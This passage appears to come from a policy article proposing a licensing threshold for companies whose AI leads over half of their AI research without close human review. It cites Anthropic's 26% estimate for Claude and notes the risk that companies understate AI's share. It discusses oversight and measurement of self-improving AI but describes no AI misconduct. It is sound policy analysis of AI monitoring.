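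Casar could combine the better parts of these proposals in a bill that defines what it forbids. It might apply only to companies training models above a compute threshold and require a licence once AI leads more than half of a company's AI R&D without close human review. Only people who knowingly ignored the requirement would face prosecution. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, so such a bill would not have required the company to get a licence then, though it might by the middle of 2027.

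The limit's weak point would be measurement. Anthropic's 26% figure relies on ratings by its own models, and a company close to the limit would have an incentive to understate AI's share. Before Congress could enforce a 50% limit, or any other, federal evaluators would need their own way of measuring how much research AI leads. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let them start collecting the data.
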